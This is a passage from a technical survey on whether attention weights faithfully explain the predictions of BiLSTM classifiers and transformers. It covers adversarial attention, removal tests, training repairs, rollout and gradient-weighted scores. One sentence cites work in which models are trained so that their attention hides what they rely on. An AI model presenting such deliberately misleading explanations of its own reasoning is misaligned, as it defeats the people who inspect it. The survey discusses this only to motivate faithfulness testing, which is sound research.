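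Wiegreffe and Pinter next measured how much attention weights vary by chance. They trained eight models that differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial parameter values, and compared their attention weights with those of the original model. The weights were surprisingly stable on SST but varied widely for negative summaries in the diabetes data. Finding very different weights for those summaries is therefore less significant than it seems, since retraining alone can produce them. But this variation is also a problem for anyone who reads the heatmaps, because the highlighted words depend partly on the random seed.

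### An adversary trained on the whole dataset

For their most demanding test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a second BiLSTM, the adversary, to copy the original model's predictions while using different attention. It minimises the following loss, summed over the texts in each training batch:

L = TVD(ŷ′, ŷ) − λ × KL(α′ ‖ α)

The primes mark the adversary's predictions and attention weights. The first term penalises differences in predictions, and the second rewards distance between the attention weights. A larger λ makes distance count more. The adversary has one set of parameters for the entire dataset, so its attention weights cannot vary freely from text to text.

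Wiegreffe and Pinter report results for many values of λ. The table gives four for IMDB, where the original model's F1 was 0.902, and four for diabetes, where it was 0.775.

| Dataset | λ | Distance from original weights (JSD) | Change in prediction (TVD) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0 | 0.043 | 0.011 | 0.906 |
| | 0.0008 | 0.405 | 0.014 | 0.906 |
| | 0.001 | 0.615 | 0.022 | 0.905 |
| | 0.005 | 0.691 | 0.038 | 0.888 |
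| Diabetes | 0 | 0.098 | 0.012 | 0.779 |
| | 0.0002 | 0.409 | 0.015 | 0.775 |
| | 0.001 | 0.646 | 0.051 | 0.690 |
| | 0.005 | 0.693 | 0.067 | 0.645 |

Rival models do exist for all four remaining datasets. On each, an adversary reached an average JSD above 0.4 with an F1 close to the original's. Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledge that most of their results support the claim that attention is easy to manipulate, but they conclude that Jain and Wallace's search considerably exaggerated how easy, because the search reached larger distances with smaller changes in the predictions.

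I think the exaggeration is modest on IMDB. The adversary reached a JSD of 0.615 with no loss of F1, and its average TVD of 0.022 is only 0.011 higher than that of a model trained purely to copy the original. The results on SST are similar. The adversary exceeded a JSD of 0.6 there and still had an F1 between 0.80 and 0.82, compared with 0.831 for the original. On the diabetes data, a comparable JSD lowered F1 by more than eight points. The uniform-weight test helps explain the difference. Attention adds seven points of F1 on diabetes but only about two on IMDB and one on SST, so changing the weights can do little harm to F1 on those two datasets.

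Wiegreffe and Pinter show both kinds of alternative weights for one IMDB phrase, "brilliant and moving performances by tom and peter finch". The text-by-text search put all the attention on one arbitrary word, while the trained adversary had to leave several words with weights above 0.1. The original model, the same model with the searched weights, and the adversary all rated the phrase positive with a score above 0.998, where σ is nearly flat.

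In *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) argue that such adversaries differ from the original mostly in ways that have no effect. If the number of tokens in a text exceeds the number of entries in a hidden state by more than one, some changes to the weights leave the average c unchanged. They remove the part of the weights that doesn't affect c and call the rest "efficient attention". They repeated the adversarial training on four datasets and report negligible differences in efficient attention between the original and adversarial models.

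This can account for only some of the alternatives. A 19-token SST sentence has far fewer tokens than the hidden states in these BiLSTMs have entries (at least 128), so there is normally nothing to remove. The alternatives for short texts come from the output layer, which reduces c to a single number. Naim and Asher's results also depend on how they measure distance. The weighted Euclidean distance between the two models' efficient attention was 0.15 on AG News, 0.33 on IMDB and 0.70 on 20 Newsgroups.

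### Are the alternative weights as useful?

An adversary's weights might lead to the right predictions and still be a worse guide to the words that matter. Wiegreffe and Pinter tested this with a simpler network that processes each word on its own. It forms a weighted average like the BiLSTM's, but the weights come from outside the network and stay fixed while it trains. If a set of weights picks out relevant words, it should help a network that has no access to context.

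| Model | Weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | learned | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| BiLSTM | uniform | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Word-level network | uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Word-level network | learned by itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Word-level network | from the original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
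| Word-level network | from the adversary (λ = 0.001) | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On every dataset, the word-level network did better with the original BiLSTM's weights than with weights it learned by itself, and with the BiLSTM's weights it even beat a BiLSTM with uniform weights. The adversary's weights did much worse than the original's on three of the four datasets, and worse than uniform weights on SST and IMDB. The exception was Anaemia, where Wiegreffe and Pinter note that the adversary had stayed closer to the original, with a JSD of about 0.58 compared with more than 0.61 on the other datasets.

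I think this is the best evidence in the exchange that learned attention isn't arbitrary. But it is only indirect evidence about faithfulness, because weights can be useful to a second network without reflecting how the first one reached its prediction. The BiLSTM has also processed the whole text before it computes its weights, so the weights could already contain some information about the prediction. For instance, if its encoding of a review already indicates that the review is negative, it might put more weight on the negative words.

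The IMDB adversary has an F1 of 0.905 with its own BiLSTM, but its attention weights give 0.700 when used in the word-level network. A likely reason is that the adversary's encoder moved information about the important words into the hidden states at other positions. If so, its heatmap would be faithful, since the prediction depends on the positions it highlights, but it would be of little use for identifying the important words.

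### Does an explanation have to be the only one?

For the review that contains both "awful" and "dreadful", a heatmap that highlights "awful" is not false just because another could highlight "dreadful". Naim and Asher suggest that alternative weights may be harmless in such cases, and give the similar example of a review with several favourable passages. This fits Wiegreffe and Pinter's second objection, that an explanation need not be exclusive. Jain and Wallace anticipate this point and answer that a model with several plausible explanations should highlight all of them, but they accept that others may be satisfied with a merely sufficient explanation.

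"Waste" and "was" are a harder case, because "was" is not a reason to dislike a film. But the BiLSTM mixes information from neighbouring words, so the hidden state at "was" may contain information about "waste". If it does, the two heatmaps conflict only when we read them as describing words rather than hidden states. The example would then be better evidence against reading attention weights as describing words than against the weights themselves.

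Jain and Wallace's narrower conclusion still holds after the reply. In the classification tasks, very different attention weights can give the same predictions, so a heatmap doesn't show that the model needed to attend to the highlighted words. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) still cites their result for this point. Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that the result should make people hesitate before treating attention as the one true account of how a model links inputs to outputs.

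Their broader conclusion, that standard attention provides no meaningful explanation, does not follow from these experiments. A trained adversary is a different model with different hidden states, so it does not show that the original heatmap describes the original model wrongly. Realistic alternative weights are also less extreme than those found by search, and they usually help a word-level network less than the original weights do. The original weights are therefore informative, though not uniquely right. How informative they are varies, and Wiegreffe and Pinter (2020), in *Explaining machine learning models for natural language*, advise researchers to test attention separately for each task and dataset.

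Attention may still be unfaithful even if an argument against it fails. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) finds no definitive theoretical support for either side. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) cites the point about exclusivity to defend using attention to highlight sentences in legal cases, but it also tests whether those sentences affect the prediction. Such tests are necessary because Pruthi and colleagues showed that people can train models whose attention hides what the models rely on.

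### Do heavily weighted hidden states contain more information?

Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, returned to the question with a measure that involves neither gradients nor deleted words. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. They estimated it between hidden states and the model's output as follows:

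1. Rank the positions in each test text by attention weight.
2. Collect the top-ranked hidden state from every text, then the second-ranked, and so on.
3. Sort the hidden states into 50 to 200 clusters of similar vectors, so that they can be counted.
4. For each rank, estimate the mutual information between the cluster and the model's output.
5. Compare the order of the attention weights with the order of the mutual information, using a version of Kendall's tau that gives more influence to the top ranks.

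For a BiLSTM with additive attention, the kind used in Jain and Wallace's main results, tau averaged 0.92. The scoring function mattered a lot. Across all the encoders Wen and colleagues tried, additive attention averaged 0.80, while the scaled dot-product attention that transformers use averaged 0.45. Agreement was also lower in models whose weights were close to uniform, so small differences in shade on a heatmap deserve little trust.

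They then checked whether the attention layer itself learns to find the informative states. When they froze the hidden states and trained a new attention layer, tau stayed the same or rose slightly. When they fixed the attention weights and retrained the rest of the model, tau fell on every dataset, by as much as 1.70 on the easiest bAbI task.

These correlations are much higher than those between attention and gradients, but they measure something different. They concern hidden states rather than words, a limitation that Wen and colleagues acknowledge. They also pool texts by rank, so a tau of 0.92 means that top-ranked states are more informative on average across a dataset, though the position with the most attention in any single review could still be uninformative.

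Wen and colleagues also trained adversaries with Wiegreffe and Pinter's loss function. In classification, tau fell by only 0.02 to 0.09, although the adversaries' weights were often far from the originals. Wen and colleagues take this as a sign that attention is robust. It also means that weights can be higher on informative hidden states in two very different heatmaps, so we cannot use a high tau to decide which words to credit.

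The adversarial training failed to produce attention that differed from the original for question answering and SNLI, although Jain and Wallace had found alternative weights for individual texts in both tasks. The difference between choosing weights for one text and training a model to produce them may therefore matter most in tasks where the model needs attention.

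## Does removing the most attended items change the prediction?

If attention weights rank hidden states by importance, removing the top-ranked state should affect the prediction more than removing another. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested this on text classifiers at about the same time as Jain and Wallace's experiments. They measured how removing a state changed the model's output, so they did not need a second explanation method as ground truth. They also tested a weaker claim than Jain and Wallace did, that the weights rank the hidden states entering the attention layer rather than the words of the text. Even so, they found that the weights were a noisy guide to which states mattered.

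### Setting weights to zero

The test works as follows:

1. Run the trained classifier and record its attention weights and class probabilities.
2. Set the weights of the chosen items to zero.
3. Divide the remaining weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Recompute the average and the prediction, leaving every hidden state as it was.
5. Record how far the class probabilities moved, and whether the most probable class changed. Serrano and Smith call such a change a decision flip.

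Without step 3, the average would shrink towards zero. That never happens in training, so the model's response might be unrepresentative.

In "film drags on", the most attended word is "film". Removing it leaves weights of 0.73 on "drags" and 0.27 on "on", and lowers the probability of a positive label from 0.26 to 0.04, which strengthens the negative prediction. Removing "drags" instead raises the probability to 0.47. The two removals shift the probability by about the same amount in opposite directions, and neither changes the predicted label.

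Serrano and Smith tested 24 models, which sort either questions from Yahoo Answers into ten topics or reviews from IMDB, Amazon or Yelp into five or ten ratings. Half of the models are hierarchical. They combine words into sentences and then sentences into a document, and the test covers only the weights on sentences. The other half form one average over all the words. Each design has versions with a recurrent encoder, with a convolutional encoder that mixes each item only with its near neighbours, and with no encoder.

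### Removing one item

For each text, Serrano and Smith removed the item with the most attention and, separately, another item chosen at random. The table gives the percentage of texts with each outcome for the hierarchical models with recurrent encoders, as reported in *Is Attention Interpretable?*

| Dataset | Only the top sentence flips the decision | Only the random sentence does | Both do | Neither does |
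|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 8.7 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 89.6 |
| IMDB | 12.2 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 84.2 |
| Amazon | 7.6 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 87.1 |
| Yelp | 8.9 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 87.7 |

Removing the top sentence changed 9% to 14% of decisions, compared with 2% to 5% for a random sentence. Removing the top item also nearly always shifted the class probabilities more than removing a random one, and most exceptions occurred when the two items had nearly equal attention weights. But even when the top item's weight was 0.4 higher, the two removals often had nearly the same effect.

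Serrano and Smith were surprised that removing the most attended sentence so rarely changed the prediction, since the average Amazon review has only four sentences. They suggest that several sentences may each be enough to signal the class, just as "awful" and "dreadful" could each mark a review as negative.

Having more effect than a random item is also an easy test to pass. Removing an item shifts the average in proportion to αᵢ/(1 − αᵢ), which is 1 for a weight of 0.5 and about 0.01 for a weight of 0.01, so a heavily weighted item will usually have more effect than a random one in any model with this kind of attention layer. The average IMDB review has 395 words, most of which have almost no weight. In the word-level recurrent model for IMDB, removing the top word's hidden state flipped 14.6% of decisions, while removing a random word's flipped 0.2%.

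### Removing items until the decision flips

A harder test is whether attention finds the smallest set of items whose removal flips the decision. Checking every possible set would take too long, so Serrano and Smith removed items one after another in four different orders and counted how many each order needed:

- by attention weight, largest first
- by the gradient of the predicted class's probability with respect to each attention weight
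- by the product of that gradient and the attention weight
- at random

If removing items in gradient order flips a decision after three removals, and removing them in attention order takes ten, then the attention order did not find the smallest set of items that flips the decision. This is true even if gradients are a poor measure of importance in general, and the comparison does not assume that they are the correct one.

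Removing items in order of attention often flipped the prediction with fewer removals than random order, but in many models it did much worse than gradient order. In 10 of the 16 models with encoders, gradient order needed fewer removals than attention order for more than half of the test texts. In all 16, the texts where gradient order needed fewer outnumbered those where attention order did by at least 1.6 to 1. Ordering by the product usually needed slightly fewer removals than gradient order.

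The likely reason is that attention weights have no sign, so they don't show whether an item supports or opposes the prediction. The gradient with respect to αᵢ measures how strongly hidden state i supports the predicted class. Multiplying it by αᵢ gives the item's approximate contribution to the prediction, like the terms αᵢ × (θ · hᵢ) in the two-class model. In "film drags on", the gradient and the product both rank "drags" first, while attention ranks "film" first, even though removing "film" makes the decision harder to flip.

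The appendix to *Is Attention Interpretable?* also repeats the single-item test with the top item from each order. The table shows the percentage of decisions that flipped in the word-level models.

| Encoder | Top item chosen by | Yahoo Answers | IMDB | Amazon | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | attention | 9.3 | 14.6 | 7.9 | 8.3 |
| | gradient | 7.7 | 11.0 | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| | product | 13.8 | 18.5 | 11.4 | 11.0 |
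| Convolutional | attention | 7.2 | 17.5 | 8.1 | 12.9 |
| | gradient | 13.6 | 17.0 | 17.4 | 12.5 |
| | product | 20.4 | 27.2 | 35.4 | 21.7 |
| None | attention | 6.5 | 27.9 | 27.3 | 15.5 |
| | gradient | 4.8 | 11.4 | 19.9 | 7.4 |
| | product | 21.2 | 36.8 | 39.7 | 28.6 |

With the convolutional encoder on Amazon, removing a single hidden state could flip at least 35% of decisions, but removing the most attended one flipped only 8%. Ranking by the product of gradient and attention weight did better than ranking by attention in all 24 models. Ranking by the gradient alone did worse than attention in 14 of them, so its advantage in the longer test must come mostly from texts that need several removals. Removing a single item has little effect if its gradient is large but its attention weight is close to zero.

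### Why recurrent models need so many removals

In many models, the decision flipped only after a surprisingly large share of the items had been removed, whatever the order of removal. In some cases, the median text lost all or nearly all of its hidden states before the decision flipped. Among the word-level models, decisions flipped much sooner with convolutional encoders than with recurrent ones, and sooner still without an encoder.

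Serrano and Smith infer that a recurrent encoder spreads the signal from a few informative words across the hidden states of many others. They cite translation work by Koehn and Knowles (2017), where recurrent encoders shifted information about a word to a neighbouring position, so attention seemed to align words one place off.

Tutek and Šnajder (2020) provide more direct evidence of this spreading in *Staying True to Your Word*. In two-class BiLSTM classifiers, they gave each hidden state all of the attention in turn. For correctly classified texts, the predicted class had an average probability across hidden states of 0.89 on AG News, 0.71 on SST and 0.63 on IMDB. On AG News, then, putting all of the attention on almost any one position would have led to the same label.

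The removal test is also limited because the output layer in these models is linear, so the score for a text is a weighted average of the scores that its hidden states would get on their own. If every hidden state would give the same class on its own, no order of removal can change the decision. In "Film drags on", for example, none of the three hidden states would give the positive label. When a single remaining state still gave the original class, Serrano and Smith replaced the average with a vector of zeros, and they excluded texts whose label still did not change. Some of the near-total removals therefore come from texts where no order could have done better. The comparison between attention and gradients is still fair, since both orders fail equally on those texts.

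Serrano and Smith worry that people could not take in an explanation involving hundreds of tokens, but their test counts hidden states rather than tokens. A classifier could rely on the single word "waste" and still predict the same label after the hidden state at "waste" is removed, because the neighbouring states also contain information about that word. The number of states that must be removed to change the prediction therefore doesn't measure how many words the model used.

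Without an encoder, each hidden state corresponds to one word, and Serrano and Smith found that attention then did about as well as gradients or better. Part of the improvement may be because these models' decisions are easier to flip, since removing items at random also flipped them sooner in most cases. These models were also less accurate. On Amazon, accuracy was 50.2% without an encoder and 56.6% with a recurrent one.

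The parity with gradients did not carry over to other datasets. In *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021) ran a similar test on five of the datasets that Jain and Wallace had used, but deleted words from the text itself. In models that process each word separately, they had to delete 41% of the words on average to change the prediction when they ranked words by attention, and 21% when they ranked them by gradient. Deleting a word in these models has the same effect as setting its weight to zero and rescaling the rest, so the different type of removal cannot explain the gap. Since these models also don't mix information between words, mixing by the encoder is only part of the problem.

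### Training models to keep weights and words together

In 2020, two groups tried to repair the link between weights and words by changing how recurrent models train. Mohankumar and colleagues made the hidden states of a text less alike. Besides the penalty on similarity, they tried an "orthogonal" LSTM, which removes from each new hidden state whatever it shares with the sum of the earlier ones:

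hₜ = ĥₜ − [(ĥₜ · m) / (m · m)] m

Here ĥₜ is the state that an ordinary LSTM would produce, and m is the sum of the earlier states. If ĥₜ is (3, 1) and m is (2, 0), the result is (0, 1), the part of ĥₜ that is perpendicular to m.

Mohankumar and colleagues then removed hidden states in order of attention, as Serrano and Smith had. Decisions flipped much sooner in both modified models than in the ordinary LSTM. The difference was smaller in question answering, where the ordinary LSTM already put its attention on the answer word, so removing that word's state flipped the decision quickly. Decisions still flipped late in paraphrase detection, where the model has to compare whole sentences.

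They also trained a separate network to select a small set of words from which the classifier could still make accurate predictions, then measured how much attention fell on those words. On SST, the selected words received 35% of the attention in the ordinary LSTM and 62% in the one trained with the penalty. The share rose from 28% to 76% on the drug-reaction tweets, but only from 35% to 40% on Amazon reviews, although the selections there were longer.

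The penalty also reduced attention to punctuation. In Yelp reviews, punctuation marks make up 11% of the tokens but received 29% of the ordinary LSTM's attention, compared with 3% with the penalty. Mohankumar and colleagues suspect that hidden states in the ordinary LSTM summarise the context instead of representing their own words. If so, a large weight on a full stop could accurately indicate that its hidden state matters, even though the full stop itself does not.

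However, hidden states can differ from one another without representing their own words. Tutek and Šnajder addressed this more directly. They argue that learning to classify texts gives a network no reason to keep information about each word at its own position, and they tried several ways of adding one:

- "Concat" appends each word's original vector to its hidden state.
- "Tying" adds a penalty to the training loss, proportional to the average squared distance between each hidden state and its word's vector.
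- "Masked words" hides 15% of the words at random and trains the network to recover each one from the hidden state at its position.

The table shows how many points of F1 the models lost, on average over five training runs, when Tutek and Šnajder shuffled the learned attention weights.

| Dataset | Ordinary BiLSTM | Concat | Tying | Masked words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 5.0 | 4.7 | 18.0 | 15.6 |
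| AG News | 3.9 | 2.6 | 14.6 | 6.6 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 14.1 | 28.2 | 43.2 | 66.0 |
| IMDB | 13.4 | 14.0 | 43.3 | 26.5 |
| Anaemia | 22.4 | 22.2 | 27.6 | 37.7 |

With the weights intact, every modified model's F1 stayed within three points of the ordinary BiLSTM's. Tying and masked words made the models depend more on their attention weights on all five datasets. Concat made a clear difference only on 20 Newsgroups, probably because the output layer can still use the mixed information in the BiLSTM's own states. Tying also reduced how strongly the average hidden state favoured the predicted class, from 0.89 to 0.62 on AG News and from 0.71 to 0.59 on SST.

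Tutek and Šnajder count this fragility in favour of attention, since fewer sets of weights are now compatible with each prediction. The evidence is indirect, because a model can be sensitive to its weights even when the most heavily weighted word is not the most important one. They acknowledge that their methods are not foolproof and that a single bad explanation could have consequences where people base decisions on it.

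A year later, Chrysostomou and Aletras left the encoder unchanged and added a learned score for each word in the vocabulary. The score is the same wherever the word occurs, and it multiplies the word's term in the weighted average, so that c = Σ αᵢ sᵢ hᵢ. In models with additive attention, the simplest version of the method reduced the share of words they had to delete before a decision flipped. The share fell from 32% to 17% when they ranked words by the product of attention and gradient, but only from 44% to 39% when they used attention alone, which is what heatmaps usually show. Attention alone also became worse at identifying the single most important word, since deleting the top-ranked word flipped 7.3% of decisions instead of 8.4%. This makes sense because hidden state i now has a total weight of αᵢsᵢ. A heatmap of αᵢ leaves out sᵢ, but the product of attention and gradient includes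 it through the gradient with respect to αᵢ.

All of these repairs also produce a new model, so they can help someone who is about to train a classifier, but they don't explain the predictions of one already in use.

### Other tasks and deeper models

Serrano and Smith tested only classification. A decision flip is informative when there are five or ten classes and flips are hard to achieve. In translation or language modelling, where the model chooses among thousands of words, almost any removal might change the output, so a flip would be less informative. They also tested only each model's last attention layer, and note that earlier layers and the multi-headed attention of transformers could behave differently.

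Preliminary results from Tutek and Šnajder suggest that depth makes the problem worse. As they stacked more ordinary BiLSTM layers below the attention layer, shuffling the weights lowered F1 by less. The loss on SST fell from 5.0 points with one layer to 1.2 with two and 0.7 with three, and on 20 Newsgroups it fell from 14.1 to 5.6 to zero. With tying, shuffling still lowered the three-layer model's F1 on SST by 13.9 points, but the repairs did not help consistently across datasets.

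Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) apply the idea of repair by training to transformers in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*. They take an already trained language model and give each connection between two positions a gate that is either open or shut. Further training closes as many gates as possible while keeping the model's prediction error close to its original level. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, kept 0.22% of its attention connections, and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo kept 0.44%.

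Sparsity may help more here than it did in the BiLSTMs of Meister and colleagues, where the recurrent encoder mixed information across words however sparse the attention was. In a transformer, information moves between positions only through attention, so closing gates limits the mixing. Draye and colleagues tested the sparse models by replacing the activity of parts of each model and looking for the smallest set of parts that accounts for at least 90% of its preference for a correct answer over a wrong one. The sparse models needed up to four times fewer attention heads and up to 100 times fewer connections than the originals. These sets show which parts of the network produce an answer, but they do not give each input token a score.

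## Can a transformer's many attention weights be turned into a faithful score for each token?

A transformer computes many attention weights for each token, so getting one score per token means combining them. Fixed rules such as averaging give inconsistent results in large language models. Researchers have done better by measuring how the output changes when they remove text and fitting the combination to those measurements.

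### Why the weights do not add up to a score

BERT-base, a widely studied language model from 2018, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Mistral Small 3.2, from 2025, has 40 layers with 32 heads each, so each prompt token has 1,280 weights every time the model produces a new token. Different heads often give large weights to different tokens. In an example from *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Phi-3.5-mini, a small model from Microsoft, lists the lengths of a player's three field goals from a football report. One head in layer 19 gives large weights to the correct lengths, "27", "21" and "25", while two other heads give large weights to unrelated parts of the report.

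Mixing between positions is also a bigger problem than in the BiLSTM, because a transformer repeats it in every layer. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the answer depends on "key". In the sentences they plotted, the attention weights differed between words in the lowest layers but were almost uniform above the third layer.

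In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) compared the vector at each position with the embedding of the input token at that position. The similarity dropped substantially by the middle layers. They also shuffled the token embeddings, swapped positions and added noise to the attention scores, and the attention maps still looked linguistically structured. A structured-looking attention map is therefore weak evidence that its weights describe relations between words.

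Because residual connections bypass the attention steps, a token can keep much of its influence at its own position while receiving little attention. Conversely, many heads put large weights on tokens that carry little information. In BERT, these include punctuation and the special marker that separates two passages. In models that generate text, the first token tends to receive a lot of attention whatever it is, which researchers call the attention sink. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (Dangal and Shakya, 2026) reports that average attention in LLaMA-3.2-1B mostly fell with distance. But at the one distance where the sampling picked up the start of the text, average attention was 3.7 times as high as for a token five positions back.

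Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, explain how a token can have a large weight and contribute little. A head first transforms each vector xⱼ into another vector, f(xⱼ), and then adds up the weighted results:

yᵢ = αᵢ₁ f(x₁) + … + αᵢₙ f(xₙ)

Here αᵢⱼ is the weight that position i gives to position j. Position j contributes αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ), so the size of its contribution depends on the length of f(xⱼ) as well as on the weight. For example, a weight of 0.9 on a vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.09, while a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 5 adds one of length 0.5, which is more than five times as long.

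Kobayashi and colleagues ran BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages and found that attention weights and vector lengths partly cancel for uninformative tokens. They used Spearman's correlation, which, like Kendall's tau, compares two rankings on a scale from −1 to 1. The correlation between weight and length was −0.69 for the separator, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for ordinary tokens. Once they took length into account, the separator contributed little despite its large weights. This fits what Clark and colleagues (2019) suggested, that heads attend to the separator when they have nothing useful to add. BERT also has shorter vectors for common words. The correlation between a word's rarity and its vector's length was 0.75, compared with 0.06 between rarity and attention weight.

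Translation provides an independent check because people can judge which words correspond. In a German-to-English transformer, Kobayashi and colleagues obtained more accurate word alignments from the lengths of the weighted vectors than from the attention weights alone.

But length doesn't measure direction, so a long vector can still have no effect on the prediction, like the hidden state at "film" in the BiLSTM example, where θ · hᵢ was zero. The lengths also describe only one attention step, and the prediction depends on many.

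### Averaging, rollout and flow

The simplest method is to average each token's attention weights over all layers and heads. This assumes that every head is equally informative and that every position still represents its original token.

Abnar and Zuidema's attention rollout instead tries to trace each position's contents back to the input:

1. Average the heads in each layer to get one matrix W. The entry in row i and column j is the weight that position i gives to position j.
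2. Average W with the identity matrix I to get A = 0.5W + 0.5I. The identity represents the residual connection, through which each position keeps its own vector.
3. Multiply the matrices of all L layers, R = A_L × … × A₂ × A₁.
4. Read off the row of R for the position that makes the prediction.

Suppose a two-layer model reads "not good" and makes its prediction from the position of "good". The table gives each position's attention to "not" and "good", in that order.

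| Layer | Position | Attention weights | Averaged with the identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "not" | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.8, 0.2 |
| 1 | "good" | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.4, 0.6 |
| 2 | "not" | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.75, 0.25 |
| 2 | "good" | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 |

Information from "not" can reach the final vector at "good" by two routes. It can move there in layer 1 and stay, which contributes 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, or it can stay at its own position in layer 1 and move in layer 2, which contributes 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Rollout therefore scores "not" at 0.48 and "good" at 0.52. The last layer's attention weights alone would also rank "good" first, with 0.6 against 0.4 for "not", but a plain average of the two layers would rank "not" first, with 0.6 against 0.4 for "good".

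Attention flow, also by Abnar and Zuidema, treats the numbers in the last column as capacities, like the widths of pipes, and computes the most that could pass between each input token and the final position. The narrowest link limits each route, so "not" scores 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 and "good" scores 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. In larger networks, routes share links and flow requires a lot of computation. The amount grows with the fourth power of the text's length, so doubling the length multiplies it by 16. *AtMan* (2023) describes flow as too computationally demanding for large language models.

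Abnar and Zuidema found that rollout and flow correlated better with gradients and with the effects of blanking out words than raw attention did. They still urged caution because both methods rest on many simplifying assumptions. In *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026) note that rollout leaves out the value and output transformations, normalisation, and the feed-forward networks between attention steps. It therefore cannot reflect the vector lengths that Kobayashi and colleagues measured. Rollout also doesn't use the model's output, as *AtMan* points out, so a sentiment classifier's heatmap would be the same for "positive" as for "negative".

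Multiplying many matrices can also erase the differences between positions. Biccari and colleagues measure these differences with the Dobrushin coefficient, which is half the largest total absolute difference between any two rows. In the "not good" example, the coefficient falls from 0.40 after one layer to 0.22 after two, when the rows are (0.70, 0.30) and (0.48, 0.52). When the coefficient is close to zero, all rows are nearly the same, so rollout gives every position nearly the same set of token scores. This need not happen in every model, but the rows did become more alike with depth in transformers that Biccari and colleagues trained to predict people's age from metabolic measurements. They use rollout to study how attention spreads and do not regard it as a faithful attribution.

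The problem is worse in models that generate text, where each position can attend only to itself and to earlier positions. The first token can attend only to itself, so its row in the rollout matrix is always 1 followed by zeros. If all the rows become alike, they must all put nearly all their weight on the first token. Suppose a text has two tokens and the second always splits its attention evenly between them. After averaging with the identity, the second token keeps three quarters of its share in each layer. After 32 layers its share is 0.75³² ≈ 0.0001, so rollout gives the first token 99.99% of the credit. Abnar and Zuidema warned of this bias towards early tokens and recommended correcting for it.

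*Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (Lan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested rollout on Llama 3.1-8B with 350 questions whose answers appear word for word in an accompanying text. One test measured how highly each method ranked the answer's tokens, using the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking. Another removed tokens in order of score, from the top and from the bottom, and compared how much the model's perplexity (a measure of its uncertainty) rose. In this comparison, a more negative number means that removing the top-ranked tokens did more damage.

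| Method | Ranking of the answer's tokens | Removal (perplexity) |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.113 | 0.003 |
| Rollout | 0.147 | −0.039 |
| Altering attention scores and measuring the effect | 0.315 | −0.021 |
| Passing relevance back through the layers | 0.565 | −0.126 |
| Strongest weight in each layer, multiplied across layers | 0.601 | −0.118 |

Rollout was barely better than chance at finding the answer. Lan and colleagues suggest that rollout accumulates many weak signals because it adds up every route through the network. Their own method, in the last row, is also a fixed rule. For each token, it takes the largest weight from any head in each layer, raises small values so that no single layer can erase the token's score, and multiplies the results across layers. It uses only the weights at the position producing the output, which avoids the repeated mixing in rollout.

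The first column is closer to a test of plausibility and the second to a test of faithfulness, and the two can rank methods differently. The method that alters attention scores found the answer more reliably than rollout, but rollout did slightly better on removal.

### Weighting attention by gradients

In Serrano and Smith's classifiers, the product of attention and gradient identified influential hidden states better than attention alone. *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers* (Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke, 2025) tested a similar idea on BERT classifiers for film reviews and news articles. They computed the gradient of the output with respect to every attention weight, set negative gradients to zero, multiplied each gradient by its attention weight, and averaged the products over layers and heads.

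In a test that masked the highest-scoring words, scores based on attention alone did notably worse than gradient-weighted ones. One gradient-weighted version performed about as well as SHAP and needed only one forward and one backward pass. It uses only the attention row for [CLS], the special token from which BERT makes its classification.

Eggen and colleagues present these scores as Shapley values, but calling them that adds little in the version that matched SHAP. That version defines the value of a group of tokens as the sum of their gradient-weighted attention, so each token's Shapley value is its own term in the sum. The theoretical guarantees of Shapley values therefore apply to that sum, not to how the model responds when tokens are missing.

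Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, also include the value vectors. In each layer, token i scores

max(0, λᵢ × (g · vᵢ))

where vᵢ is the token's value vector, λᵢ is its attention weight, and g is the gradient of the next token's score with respect to the output of the attention step. The dot product keeps only the part of vᵢ that affects the chosen token, which solves the problem of direction. It is the same idea as αᵢ × (θ · hᵢ) in the BiLSTM, applied layer by layer.

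On Llama and Mistral models, this method did well at finding tokens whose removal changes the output, but no method was consistently best at finding tokens that are enough on their own to preserve it. Huang and Chan also replace the softmax weights with rescaled similarities between queries and keys, because softmax weights are often too concentrated on a few tokens. This means their scores don't directly summarize the model's own attention weights.

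### Learning a coefficient for each head

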